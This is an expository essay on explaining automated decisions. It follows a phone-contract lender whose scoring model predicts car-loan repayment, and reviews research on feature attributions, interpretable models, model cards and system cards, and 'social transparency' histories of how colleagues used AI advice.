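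Researchers can test which explanation better describes the model. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) try to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone, using data that played no part in producing the explanation. Across 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones, the best method depended on how strongly the features were related to each other. SHAP did best on real data with related features, but slightly worse than a simpler method when the features were independent. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose and found that some established quality measures gave the damaged versions better scores. An organisation that reports a good score for explanation quality should therefore say which measure it used, and ideally whether bad explanations score worse on that measure. None of these tests checks whether the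 inputs were true.

### Rudin's case for models that need no explaining

Rudin recommends building interpretable models from the start, which would avoid the problem. Her most quoted argument is that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a copy of it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the person reading it usually can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

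An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data on reoffending. A second model could therefore use race to imitate a risk score that never uses race directly, and make that score appear racist. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

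She argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models are often as accurate as less readable ones on tables of meaningful features, which is the kind of data most lenders have. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences performed about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the bigger gains came from being able to see and fix mistakes in the data.

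Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, narrows the claim to problems with noisy outcomes, where two people with the same data may end up differently. For these problems, many different models tend to be about equally good, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where there is less of this noise because a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. Loan repayment is clearly one of the noisy problems.

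One criticism of Rudin is that the accuracy question is less settled than she suggests. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but only by a limited margin. It also cites a study of real policy problems that supports Rudin in finding no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But that study also found that supposedly interpretable models had no built-in advantage in explainability. A decision tree with hundreds of branches, for example, is hard to read in practice.

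Another reply is that an explanation can be approximate and still help. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment, and that scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are strictly false. A doctor who can predict how a system's output will change with its inputs understands something useful about it, and the paper cites some experiments in which explanations improved decisions. It doesn't claim that such explanations are enough alone, and recommends that hospitals combine them with "institutional explanations" of who designed the system, what those people did about bias and how they worked with its users. This concedes a lot to the view that the missing information lies outside the model.

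The argument in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) doesn't carry over to lending. It concerns scientists who use a model to form hypotheses about nature and then test them. An imperfect explanation does little harm there, because an experiment will eventually expose the error. Oh also acknowledges a mathematical result that methods such as SHAP can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. A refused applicant can't test her explanation by experiment, and she normally gets only one, with no follow-up study.

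For a lending decision like this one, Rudin has the stronger argument. The data are a small, noisy table, the stakes are real, and nobody has shown that the lender would gain from a black box. Rudin deserves particular credit for raising the problem of typing errors. If people filling in the COMPAS survey make a mistake in 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one. With the lender's four inputs, the same error rate would affect about 4% of applications, and staff could check all four entries with an applicant over the phone.

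But this lender has already taken her advice. Its model is interpretable, the attribution is exact, and anyone with a calculator can check the score. The lender still refused an applicant it should have accepted. An interpretable model makes mistakes quicker to find, but someone still has to look for them.

Understanding a model also doesn't settle whether to accept it. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, the researcher Jessica Newman describes how a simple algorithm set students' exam grades in England based partly on their schools' past results. The students learned how it worked, saw that it favoured rich schools, and protested in the streets. Newman argues that explanations need to be combined with testing, auditing and accountability, and that users should not have to force the changes themselves.

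### What people expect when they ask why

Even a correct, stable and complete attribution may fail as an explanation, because it differs from the explanations people give each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. Most of this work concerns everyday explanations, so applying it to credit decisions assumes that the findings carry over. Miller argues for using this research because AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and they are poor judges of what helps a layperson.

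One finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they leave the second half unsaid. The applicant is asking why the lender refused her instead of accepting her. The attribution explains why her score was lower than the average applicant's, which she didn't ask and may not care about. She was 1.0 below the average but only 0.386 below the cut-off, so the attribution accounts for a much larger gap than the one that led to her refusal. A counterfactual comes closer to answering her question because it compares the refusal with the acceptance she wanted.

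People also rarely want the full set of causes, and they expect the explainer to pick one or two. The lender can do this, but it shouldn't assume that the cause with the largest Shapley value is the right choice. Her address had the largest value, but the missed payment was the one worth telling her about, because she could recognise and challenge a wrong entry. Miller warns that cognitive biases affect how people select causes, and a lender also has an interest in choosing a reason that nobody will dispute.

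Statistics alone seldom satisfy people. Telling an applicant that she has a 73% chance of repaying, or that people who have just moved repay less often, describes a pattern without giving a cause. Probabilities are a poor answer to "why?" unless an underlying cause comes with them, though Miller doesn't say they are useless, and whoever sets the cut-off certainly needs them.

Finally, explanations are social. Miller describes them as a transfer of knowledge in a conversation or other interaction, which the explainer fits to what they think the other person already believes. The lender believed that the applicant knew about her missed payment, so a clerk might reasonably have left it out and talked about the address instead. Had the clerk mentioned it, she would have answered that she had never missed a payment. That one fact would have changed the decision, but only if somebody at the lender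 heard it and had the authority to open her file.

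## Recording the system's purpose, data and responsibilities

The lender's formula can't reveal a wrong entry in an applicant's file. It also doesn't show why the lender built it, which past loans its weights are based on, or who approved it, so somebody has to write these down. A useful record covers the system's intended use, its target (the outcome developers trained the model to predict), where the data came from and whom it leaves out, the known limits, who made the main choices, who can change a result, and when the record expires.

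### Understanding a system through its design

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People build software for a purpose, and before they use it somebody decides that it suits that purpose. A reviewer can examine the reasons for that decision even if nobody can follow the calculation. Kroll calls this intensional understanding, a term from logic. A mathematician can define the even numbers by a rule (divisible by two) or start listing them. Likewise, a reviewer can study a system's goals and design, or collect and examine its inputs and outputs.

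Kroll wants reviewers to ask who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. In one of his examples, a credit model learns to use the quality of people's clothes because well-dressed borrowers tend to earn more. A feature attribution would accurately rank clothing among the model's most important features. But nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll expects that a review of what the model is supposed to measure would reject its use of clothing.

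Kroll is too optimistic about the availability of design records. He describes information about design decisions as always available, then concedes that it "generally is not available to the people who need it". Some developers apply learning software to whatever data they have without deciding what the result should capture. Kroll fairly calls this malpractice, but it leaves reviewers without a record of that decision. Even builders may doubt that their system's measure matches its stated goal, as some in Mozilla's survey did. Because a design record describes intentions, Kroll also wants people to measure real outcomes.

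### A half-page record for the lender

Suppose the lender's developers fill in a record for the scoring model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help staff decide on phone contracts costing 30 euros a month for 24 months. |
| Uses to avoid | Any other product. Setting prices. |
| Target | Whether a customer repaid a car loan without falling three months behind. The average loan was 9,000 euros over 48 months. |
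| Data | 12,000 car loans that the lender granted from 2015 to 2019. No phone contracts, no refused applicants, few people under 25. |
| Known limits | The developers tested the model on other car loans, never on phone contracts. It can't detect a wrong entry in a file. |
| Main choices | The manager in charge of lending chose the car-loan target in 2023, when the lender had no phone customers. The developers wanted to wait for a year of phone payments. The manager refused because of the launch date. |
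| Who can change a result | A senior clerk in the applications team can correct an entry and run the score again. The manager can overrule the score. |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the product, data, formula or cut-off changes. |

The refused applicant's score of 0.73 is actually her estimated probability of repaying a car loan. The formula doesn't include the size or length of a loan, so it would give her the same score for a 9,000-euro car as for a phone. Without interest, the car would cost her about 190 euros a month out of an income of 2,500, whereas the phone costs 30. Her Shapley values still add up correctly, but they divide a prediction about car loans among the four features.

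She may well be a safer customer than her score suggests, since the payments are so much smaller. But a borrower who stops paying for a car can lose the car, which is a strong reason to keep paying, and a phone customer may not face a similar loss. Only data on phone payments can settle whether she is safer. The accounts team now has some, but only for people the lender accepted.

The entry on the main choices makes the problem easier to fix. It shows that the car-loan target was a stopgap and that the manager refused the developers' better idea for a reason that no longer applies. Without that entry, a new manager would probably assume that someone chose the target with phones in mind.

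### A label for one profession

The lender's record has to serve several kinds of reader. Sloane, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems*, start from a single profession instead. They argue that nobody can make a system perfectly transparent to everyone, so designers should fit the information to particular professions, business processes and groups. They call this contextual transparency, and NYU Tandon's *Better transparency*, the university's account of the work, sets out three principles for it:

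1. **Social science.** Find out, through interviews or surveys, which professionals rely on the system, how they use it and what they need to know to do their jobs better.
2. **Engineering.** Work out what data the system takes in, how it delivers its results and what its technical constraints are.
3. **Design.** Connect the information to an outcome that people want from the system, such as a more diverse pool of candidates.

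Sloane and colleagues applied the principles to recruiters who use LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool for finding job candidates. Recruiters enter a Boolean search (keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT) and get a ranked list of people. In early results from a study that was still running, recruiters usually double-checked the ranking rather than trusting it blindly, and often changed their keywords. They also said that not knowing how the tool worked made it harder to recruit for diversity.

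The proposed remedy is a "nutritional label", like the one on a food packet. Julia Stoyanovich, one of the researchers, had already helped build a labelling tool for rankings in general, described in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018). The tool displays small panels about a ranking, including one that marks it as fair or unfair and that users can expand to see the calculation. The 2023 paper includes a typology of such labels and a prototype for rankers like LinkedIn Recruiter. The prototype combines passive factors, which concern how the system and recruiting work in general, with active factors, which concern the recruiter's current search and change with it. The label would appear within the recruiter's normal workflow.

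A feature attribution might explain the third-place candidate's position by showing that her experience raised her rank and her location lowered it. But the recruiter is deciding whether to rewrite the search, so it would be more useful to know whether the results match what the search was meant to find, and perhaps whether one keyword has excluded most of the women. The label could help because it deals with the search, and its passive factors could cover what the tool takes into account in every search.

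Sloane and colleagues suggested testing the label with interviews, recruiters' work diaries and, if possible, a trial in which only some recruiters see it. No published test seems to have followed. Sloane's later column *Boolean Clashes* (2025) doesn't mention the label, but it describes a change in search tools that would make such a label harder to build. Recruiters can predict what a keyword will do in an ordinary Boolean search, but AI-driven search interprets the keywords. A recruiter who needs someone living in New York City for tax reasons may get candidates from Hoboken, New Jersey, and a few hours later the same search may bring up people from the Hudson Valley. An active factor that described the search accurately could therefore be wrong within hours.

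Some recruiters respond by running many searches, saving all the results in a spreadsheet and going through them by hand. Some also guess candidates' gender or race from where they live or studied, hoping to keep the pool diverse. Sloane points out that these workarounds use up the time the tool was supposed to save and can let human bias back in.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers more often use one of three general formats, which differ mainly in how much of the system they cover.

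| | Datasheet | Model card | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One dataset | One model | The whole system in use |
| What it records | Why and how someone collected the data, what it contains, recommended uses | Intended and unsuitable uses, test results for different groups, decision thresholds | Purpose, how the model fits into the work, safeguards, oversight, ways to report problems |
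| Usual writer | Whoever made the dataset | The model's developers | The deployer's product or risk staff, or an auditor |
| Main readers | People choosing data for a model | People comparing or adapting models | Managers, users and auditors |
| What the lender would enter | 12,000 car loans, no refused applicants | Accuracy on car loans, no test on phone contracts | The clerk who can run the score again |

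*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with one describing how it behaves and what to use it for. Filling in the datasheet is also meant to make dataset creators think about what they are doing. The later journal version warns that a model is unlikely to perform well in a setting that doesn't match its training data, which is the lender's problem.

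Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), so that people could compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as accuracy. A model card gives test results for separate groups because a model with a good average score can still fail for older women, for example.

A model card can't cover what happens after someone builds the model into a product. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises throughout the chain from data to product. *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022) uses the same name for a card that internal or external auditors fill in after evaluating the system. Readers should check who wrote a system card, because a company's description of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

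In *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a Google-funded guide for managers, Smith and Luka (2026) divide the documentation by role. Documenting datasets and models is mostly the provider's job, while the deployer has to document the system, including the instructions it gives the model and what happens when something goes wrong. They admit that the division is less clear when a company both builds a model and runs a chatbot on it, because it often publishes one document for both. Where the provider and deployer are separate, the division is sensible, because a provider can't know, for example, which clerk at the lender has permission to correct a file.

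### What organisations fill in

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, and the 32,111 with cards (about 43%) accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
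|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had made the model but left out how well it worked and where it failed. Only 8.1% of the cards' sections on uses mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses. Keyword detection will have missed some limitations that developers described under other headings, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Software generated about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact, so some of them reflect a default setting more than a decision to disclose.

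Liang and colleagues then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in a comparison group. Downloads rose by about 2% in both the other batch of 26 models and its comparison group, though the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. With so few models, this is weak evidence that cards increase use, and a download doesn't show that anybody read the card.

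*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards from the same platform. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% covered unsuitable uses. These figures are far higher than the earlier ones, but they don't prove that documentation has improved, because the sample was small and the method was different.

If anything, the companies behind the largest models have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other organisations build on) against 100 indicators. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models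 and the effects of that use.

Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators, added new companies, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies. But some disclosures did disappear. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good test result comes from memorization.

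An organisation that builds on one of these models may be unable to fill in the "data" field at all. Smith and Luka advise it to record what it does and doesn't know about the model, and to consider openness when choosing a provider. This seems right, because a reader who finds an entry such as "the provider does not disclose this" at least knows about the gap, whereas a blank might be an oversight. The index counts what companies publish, so even IBM's score of 95 measures what Heald would call nominal transparency.

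### Keeping the record current and short

Critics of this documentation object, with some justification, that it goes out of date and that nobody reads it. Smith and Luka acknowledge that frequent model changes make documents outdated and can turn documentation into box-ticking. Only about a third of the end-users in their team's 2026 survey reported ever accessing a model card. A record can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. Kroll describes how changes in the world undermine the assumptions in old data, as a rise in rents might at the lender. The lender's record therefore has a fixed expiry date, as well as a list of changes that would make it expire sooner.

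To keep the record current, Smith and Luka want every system to have a named owner who updates it whenever the model, the workflow or the risks change. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) proposes adding checks to the software release process that would flag missing documentation. These checks would catch an empty field, but probably not one that accurately reads "car loans" in the record of a phone business, because somebody has to notice the mismatch.

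*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) proposes updating the template too, to reflect what developers write in the model cards of the most downloaded and most liked models. This would keep the template current with new technology, but it could also spread poor documentation practices. In 2022, 61 of the 100 most downloaded models had no section on limitations, so a template based on their cards might have dropped that section.

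The usual proposal for documents that go unread is to put a short summary above the details. Anthropic, for instance, publishes condensed summaries for deployers alongside detailed technical reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gives researchers and other readers separate views of the same record. In a small pilot, the weighted model cards cut prose by about 38% without losing facts. Their full template still has 217 entries, so someone has to decide which ones a busy reader sees first.

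Shorter documents can still go unread. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) therefore includes questions for providers about how they confirmed with recruiters that they had chosen the right level of transparency, and how they verify that recruiters interpret the output correctly, for example through surveys after the tool is in use. The lender could start by giving its half-page record to a clerk who has never seen it and asking what the score predicts. If the clerk answers "whether she'll pay for the phone", the record needs to mention the car loans at the top.

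## Showing how other people have used the system's advice

The lender's half-page record states what the scoring model is for and who may overrule it. A clerk looking at a score of 0.73 still can't see what colleagues did with similar scores, or how those cases turned out. Social transparency means adding that history to the system's output. The four elements of social transparency, often called the 4W, are who did what with the advice, when, and why.

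Beside the refused applicant's score, the clerk might see three earlier cases:

| Who | What | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior clerk | Corrected an entry and ran the score again, which raised it from 0.74 to 0.86. The customer has paid every month. | March 2026 | "The missed payment belonged to someone with the same name." |
| Manager in charge of lending | Overruled a score of 0.78 and accepted. The customer stopped paying after four months. | January 2026 | "Sounded reliable on the phone." |
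| Clerk | Followed a score of 0.72 and refused. | October 2025 | No comment |

The senior clerk's case is the most useful here because the missed payment on this applicant's record is also an error. A clerk who has just read about a mix-up of names has a reason to ask the applicant about the entry before refusing her.

Software can log who made a decision, what they decided and when, using the clerk's login, the button they pressed and the clock. The accounts team can add the outcome later. Only a person can supply the reason, and the clerk who refused an applicant in October didn't give one. That case will also never have an outcome, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have paid.

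### Where the idea comes from

Designers wanted software to show people what their colleagues were doing long before AI advice was common. In *Social Translucence*, Erickson and Kellogg (2000) asked what makes face-to-face conversation work and how software could reproduce it for large groups. They wanted systems to provide visibility, awareness and accountability. At the lender, a clerk would see that colleagues phone applicants about missed payments (visibility), take this into account (awareness), and know that the same colleagues can see whether she phones too (accountability).

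Stuart and colleagues later coined the term social transparency for online networks, where people also watch exchanges they take no part in. Their framework covers who the others are, what they share and how they interact. An observer can work out from these interactions what a group regards as normal.

Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Explainability*, borrowed the term "social transparency" and applied it to AI. Like Miller, they treat explanation as a social process. One seller told them he could use his company's pricing tool only because other sellers gave him the background on each client. The tool's own explanation was a confidence level and what he called gibberish.

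### The pricing study

Ehsan and colleagues began with four workshops for 21 people from eight technology companies. The participants drew mock-ups of AI tools for sales, cybersecurity, hiring and healthcare, and discussed what they would want to know about the other people using them. They came up with the 4W themselves. Designers of software for group work already had a similar list, but without "why".

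The researchers then interviewed 29 people by video during the Covid-19 pandemic. All had used, designed or developed AI systems, though most worked outside sales. Each played a salesperson who had to quote a price to an invented client. An AI tool recommended $100 and showed the main factors behind that price, such as the cost of the product and the sales quota. The participant named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.

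Next, the interviewer showed the participant a summary of how the rest of the team had handled the tool's recommendations. Most colleagues had rejected the recommended price. The interviewer then showed the records of three colleagues, one at a time. Each record gave the colleague's name, photo and job title, their decision, whether the sale went through, the date, and a comment. One was from a director called Jess, who had sold below cost during the pandemic to keep a customer. After seeing the records, the participant gave a final price and confidence rating.

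| | Before the records | After the records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.7 | $73.8 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.2 | $15.8 |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident.

Participants also ranked the four elements by importance. "What" came first, with a mean rank of 1.90, followed by "why" (1.97), "who" (3.03) and "when" (3.10). Summed across the 29 participants, the ranks for "what" and "why" differ by only two places, so the two are better treated as tied. The order stayed the same when participants thought about their own fields. Several used the outcome to decide whether the comment was worth reading.

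Ehsan and colleagues sort what the participants learned into three levels of context. The technological level is the track record of the AI's advice and what people did with it. The decision level is local knowledge about similar cases, such as a client's quirks or a budget cut made after the model was trained. Participants called this "crew knowledge". The organisational level covers what the company tolerates and whom to ask. Participants inferred from Jess's discount that the company values relationships with customers, and some wanted to contact the colleagues in the records.

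### Moving a decision and improving it

Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the records helped people set prices "more cautiously". The figures probably can't support this, because the exercise had no correct price. A seller who drops from $110 to $74 is less likely to lose the sale but more likely to lose money, so the lower price isn't clearly more cautious.

The records were also skewed towards discounts. Most of the team had turned down the recommended price, and a director had gone below cost. "Success" meant closing the sale, which is easier at a low price, so even a needlessly cheap sale would have counted. If the three colleagues had all sold at $130, both prices and confidence might well have gone up.

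There was no control group, so some participants might have changed their price just because they were asked twice. That is unlikely to explain a fall of a third, but without a control group we can't separate the effect of the comments from the effects of the names and the summary. The narrower spread of prices is also ambiguous, because prices would converge whether participants learned the same relevant fact or copied the same director.

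The study establishes that this kind of context substantially changes decisions and that people who work with AI consider it relevant. Ehsan and colleagues claim little more, calling their findings formative rather than evaluative and stating that they didn't design the study to measure an effect.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) later makes a stronger claim about the study, that the 4W helped people calibrate their trust in the AI. Calibrated trust rises when the advice is good and falls when it is bad, but the participants saw only one piece of advice, of unknown quality. Many felt that they could judge the tool better, which does not show that their trust was calibrated.

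Ehsan and Riedl are more persuasive about where the method can be used. People can attach the 4W to any output, even if the model is completely opaque or its owner won't let anyone inspect it. This matters for large language models, because a schoolboy who uses a chatbot for his homework could make some use of a note that the last three summaries contained invented authors, but knowing what makes one artificial neuron respond wouldn't help him.

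### A controlled test with second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports the kind of test that the pricing study lacked, though of a much simpler version of the idea. In the study, 428 online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdict, and some also saw another worker's. Since each review had a correct answer, the researchers could count how often people accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejected right advice (under-reliance).

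When people always saw a colleague's verdict, over-reliance (following the AI's wrong advice) fell, but under-reliance (rejecting its correct advice) rose. These effects offset each other, and accuracy didn't change significantly. People also took longer and became more confident in the decisions they got right. Lu et al. attribute much of the problem to colleagues who disagreed with the AI when it was correct.

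A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI model, so the content mattered more than the source. But this is weak evidence about whether people would copy a boss, because the human source was an anonymous stranger.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. The result is promising, though it comes only from people who chose to ask. It fits a suggestion from the pricing interviews that the history should appear only when someone wants it.

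None of these people saw a reason, a date or an outcome. A reason such as "the missed payment belonged to someone with the same name" gives a clerk something specific to check, which a bare "negative" does not. The full 4W might therefore do better than a second opinion, but it might also do worse, since a plausible comment can make a wrong decision more persuasive. Until someone runs a comparable trial with reasons and outcomes, Lu and colleagues' result is a good argument against assuming that more context makes decisions more accurate.

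### A year in a cancer hospital

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest field trial so far, which took place in radiation oncology. The researchers studied a commercial AI tool that drafts radiation plans, during the tool's first year at a five-site North American hospital system. They worked with 42 staff: 15 doctors, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who draw up the treatment plans) and 8 administrators.

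Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months some clinicians admitted accepting plans they didn't understand, and one said his intuition was rusting. The researchers then added a 4W history to the tool. Clinicians could see, for example, that a colleague had rejected a plan because a foreign patient's visa limited the choice of treatment, a fact the AI had no access to. Participants said the history reminded them to question the tool and let them learn from how others handled difficult cases.

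This was real use with consequences at stake, so it is better evidence than the pricing exercise that people will write and read such comments. It is weak evidence about the comments' effect, because no comparison group worked without the history, the researchers relied on interviews, workshops and observation, and Ehsan had helped develop the idea being tried.

Staff were reviewing the 4W logs in a workshop by month six, yet by month nine at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. Their skills might have declined further without the history, but nobody can tell. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues concede that the history can't address the root causes, and propose adding regular practice without the AI and a review whenever someone approves plans instantly.

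### Copying, surveillance and unreliable comments

Participants in the pricing study raised most of the objections themselves. The first was that people would copy each other, especially senior colleagues. Some took Jess's discount as permission to offer one. A cybersecurity analyst said that if someone else has done the same thing, "you are safe", because the risk is shared. Following others for this reason can protect a person's career, but it is a poor way to decide whether the AI is right. An HR manager thought groupthink would be even worse in hiring.

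One remedy, which several participants suggested, is to hide names and show only general roles, or to show totals for the whole team. But a clerk who can't see who wrote a comment can't call them or tell whether they are a specialist or a beginner. Totals might even make people more likely to follow the majority. Asking people to make up their own minds before they see the advice seems more promising. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) recommends this for AI output, and the same precaution could cover colleagues' decisions.

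The second objection was that the history could be used for surveillance, because a log of who overruled the system and how it turned out also records each employee's mistakes. Ehsan and colleagues reply that the teams themselves should decide who sees what. The hospital followed this fairly closely. Only clinicians could read the history, they could mask their names, and the researchers kept it separate from performance data. Clinicians called this "safe enough".

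Even so, staff took the logs to management. One team used them to prevent a staff reduction, and a doctor cited 23 breaches of dose limits in one month that people had caught and the AI had missed. This is a legitimate use of evidence, and it may be the strongest reason for employees to want such a record. But once they have used the favourable entries in an argument about jobs, they will find it harder to refuse a manager who asks for the rest.

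People can value transparency without wanting the AI's use recorded. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a European university hospital where 25 of 29 respondents rated AI transparency important or very important, but participants rejected a proposal to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan.

The third group of problems concerns the comments. They go out of date when the market changes or a developer updates the model, and after a few months there may be too many to read. Ehsan and colleagues suggest marking comments that refer to an earlier version, letting users filter for cases they consider similar, and checking comments for quality. Where nobody has recorded a reason, the system could link to the relevant guideline. The researchers have less of an answer to who will write the comments. One designer pointed out that oncologists are so short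 of time that it is hard to get any feedback from them, and that the system doesn't work without it.

Selective comments are harder to spot than old ones. In a workshop on the hospital researchers' wider proposals, a dosimetrist described every documented rejection of the AI's advice as part of "a case file for my own necessity". Someone with that motive has good reason to record the AI's failures, but no reason to record the cases where it was right and they were wrong. A new colleague who learned about the tool from these records would trust it too little.

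The lender's history is biased the other way, toward following the score, even if everybody is honest. The log shows a failure when staff overrule a refusal and the customer stops paying, but shows nothing when they follow the score and refuse someone who would have paid. A clerk reading a hundred such cases would see every overruled refusal that went badly and none of the wrongful refusals, and would probably conclude that it is best to follow the score. The lender could put a warning about this beside the table, but to correct the bias it would have to accept a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off and see whether they pay.

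A comment about one applicant can also reveal private information about another. The note about the mix-up of names is still useful without the names, so the lender should keep identifying details out of the history.

### When software describes the colleagues

In the 4W, people give their own reasons. Many companies now have systems that infer this kind of information, such as who knows about a subject, by searching documents, emails and meeting transcripts. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) compares these systems to the mirror in Lewis Carroll's story because they show an organisation a distorted picture of itself.

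Because the software relies on what it can count, it may treat the number of documents someone has written as a measure of expertise and overlook the person everybody goes to for help. Colleagues who trust the list will then ask the wrong people, who get extra work. Employees also care how others see them, so a poor profile can damage their motivation and their opinion of their own work.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues therefore want more than system transparency, their term for an account of the algorithm. They also want procedural transparency, about how the system operates in the organisation, and transparency of outcomes, about what happens when people use it for a long time. They reject the idea that more transparency is always better, since showing one thing usually means leaving out another. Most of the group work at Microsoft, which sells such a system, and their argument rests on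 a literature review and discussions with AI researchers there. They identify plausible harms but do not measure how common they are.

The warning also applies to the 4W. Ehsan and colleagues suggest using language software to condense the comments when there are too many. A clerk would then read a model's summary of why colleagues distrusted the system. If the summary turned "belonged to someone with the same name" into "data quality issues", the clerk would lose the one useful detail. A link to the original comment would at least let the clerk check.

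### Explanation as part of the job

A comment box relies on one person knowing the reason and being able to write it down. Herrmann describes a pump manufacturer where no single person knows the reason. The company's AI monitors pumps at customers' sites and flags unusual readings. Data analysts work out which readings set off the alarm, and service technicians judge whether they indicate a fault or something rare but normal. Once the team understands the alarm, it can add a rule to a simpler program, which can display the rule the next time it applies.

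Herrmann concludes that explanation is an organisational task. Management has to allow time for it during normal work, and employees need to know that their colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it when they challenge the AI. He describes different levels of effort, ranging from companies that expect hardly any need for explanations after the launch to those that use them throughout the organisation and with partners. The account is based on interviews and group discussions at two manufacturers and doesn't compare the quality of their decisions. It does show the work that social transparency requires, which the pricing study could leave out because its comments had already been written.

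People don't express all their reasons in comments. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows clinicians who assess infants for cerebral palsy with an AI system that estimates the risk. The developers had assumed that the clinicians would want technical explanations of how the system worked. Then, during a disagreement about one infant, they watched a clinician replay a few seconds of video, pointing at the screen and humming doubtfully until her colleagues leaned in and began to nod. The developers then thought of having the system show which snippets carried the higher risk, so that clinicians could rewatch them and judge for themselves.

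## Explaining a system to its developers

The developers of the infant-assessment tool learned what clinicians needed by watching clinicians disagree over a video. Developers also need explanations themselves, to find out why a system fails, decide what to change, and check that the change worked. Model-level methods suit developers better than they suit any other audience, because a developer can retrain the model, test it on thousands of cases, and discard an explanation that turns out to be wrong. But finding the cause of a failure, choosing a change, and checking the result each also depend on facts from outside the model.

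| Step | What developers can get from the model | What they need from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Error rates for separate groups of cases, feature attributions for the failures, the most similar training examples | Complaints, overrides, and what happened after the decision |
| Decide what to change | How the output moves when they alter an input, drop a feature or correct a label | Why the data look the way they do |
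| Check the change | Results on cases they set aside beforehand, for the failing group and for everyone else | Whether staff still overrule the system or have started using it differently |

Developers easily neglect the last column because they usually test a model on past cases with known outcomes. The lender's model could pass such a test and still cause trouble if clerks treated a score of 0.79 as a firm no, and the test data would not reveal this. Developers can start by looking at overrides, though an override shows only that a clerk disagreed with the model, and the clerk may have been wrong.

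### Who used explanations inside companies

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Several also worried about drift, where the data coming in after release no longer resemble the training data. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted, but wanted to know whether the drifted features mattered to the model's predictions.

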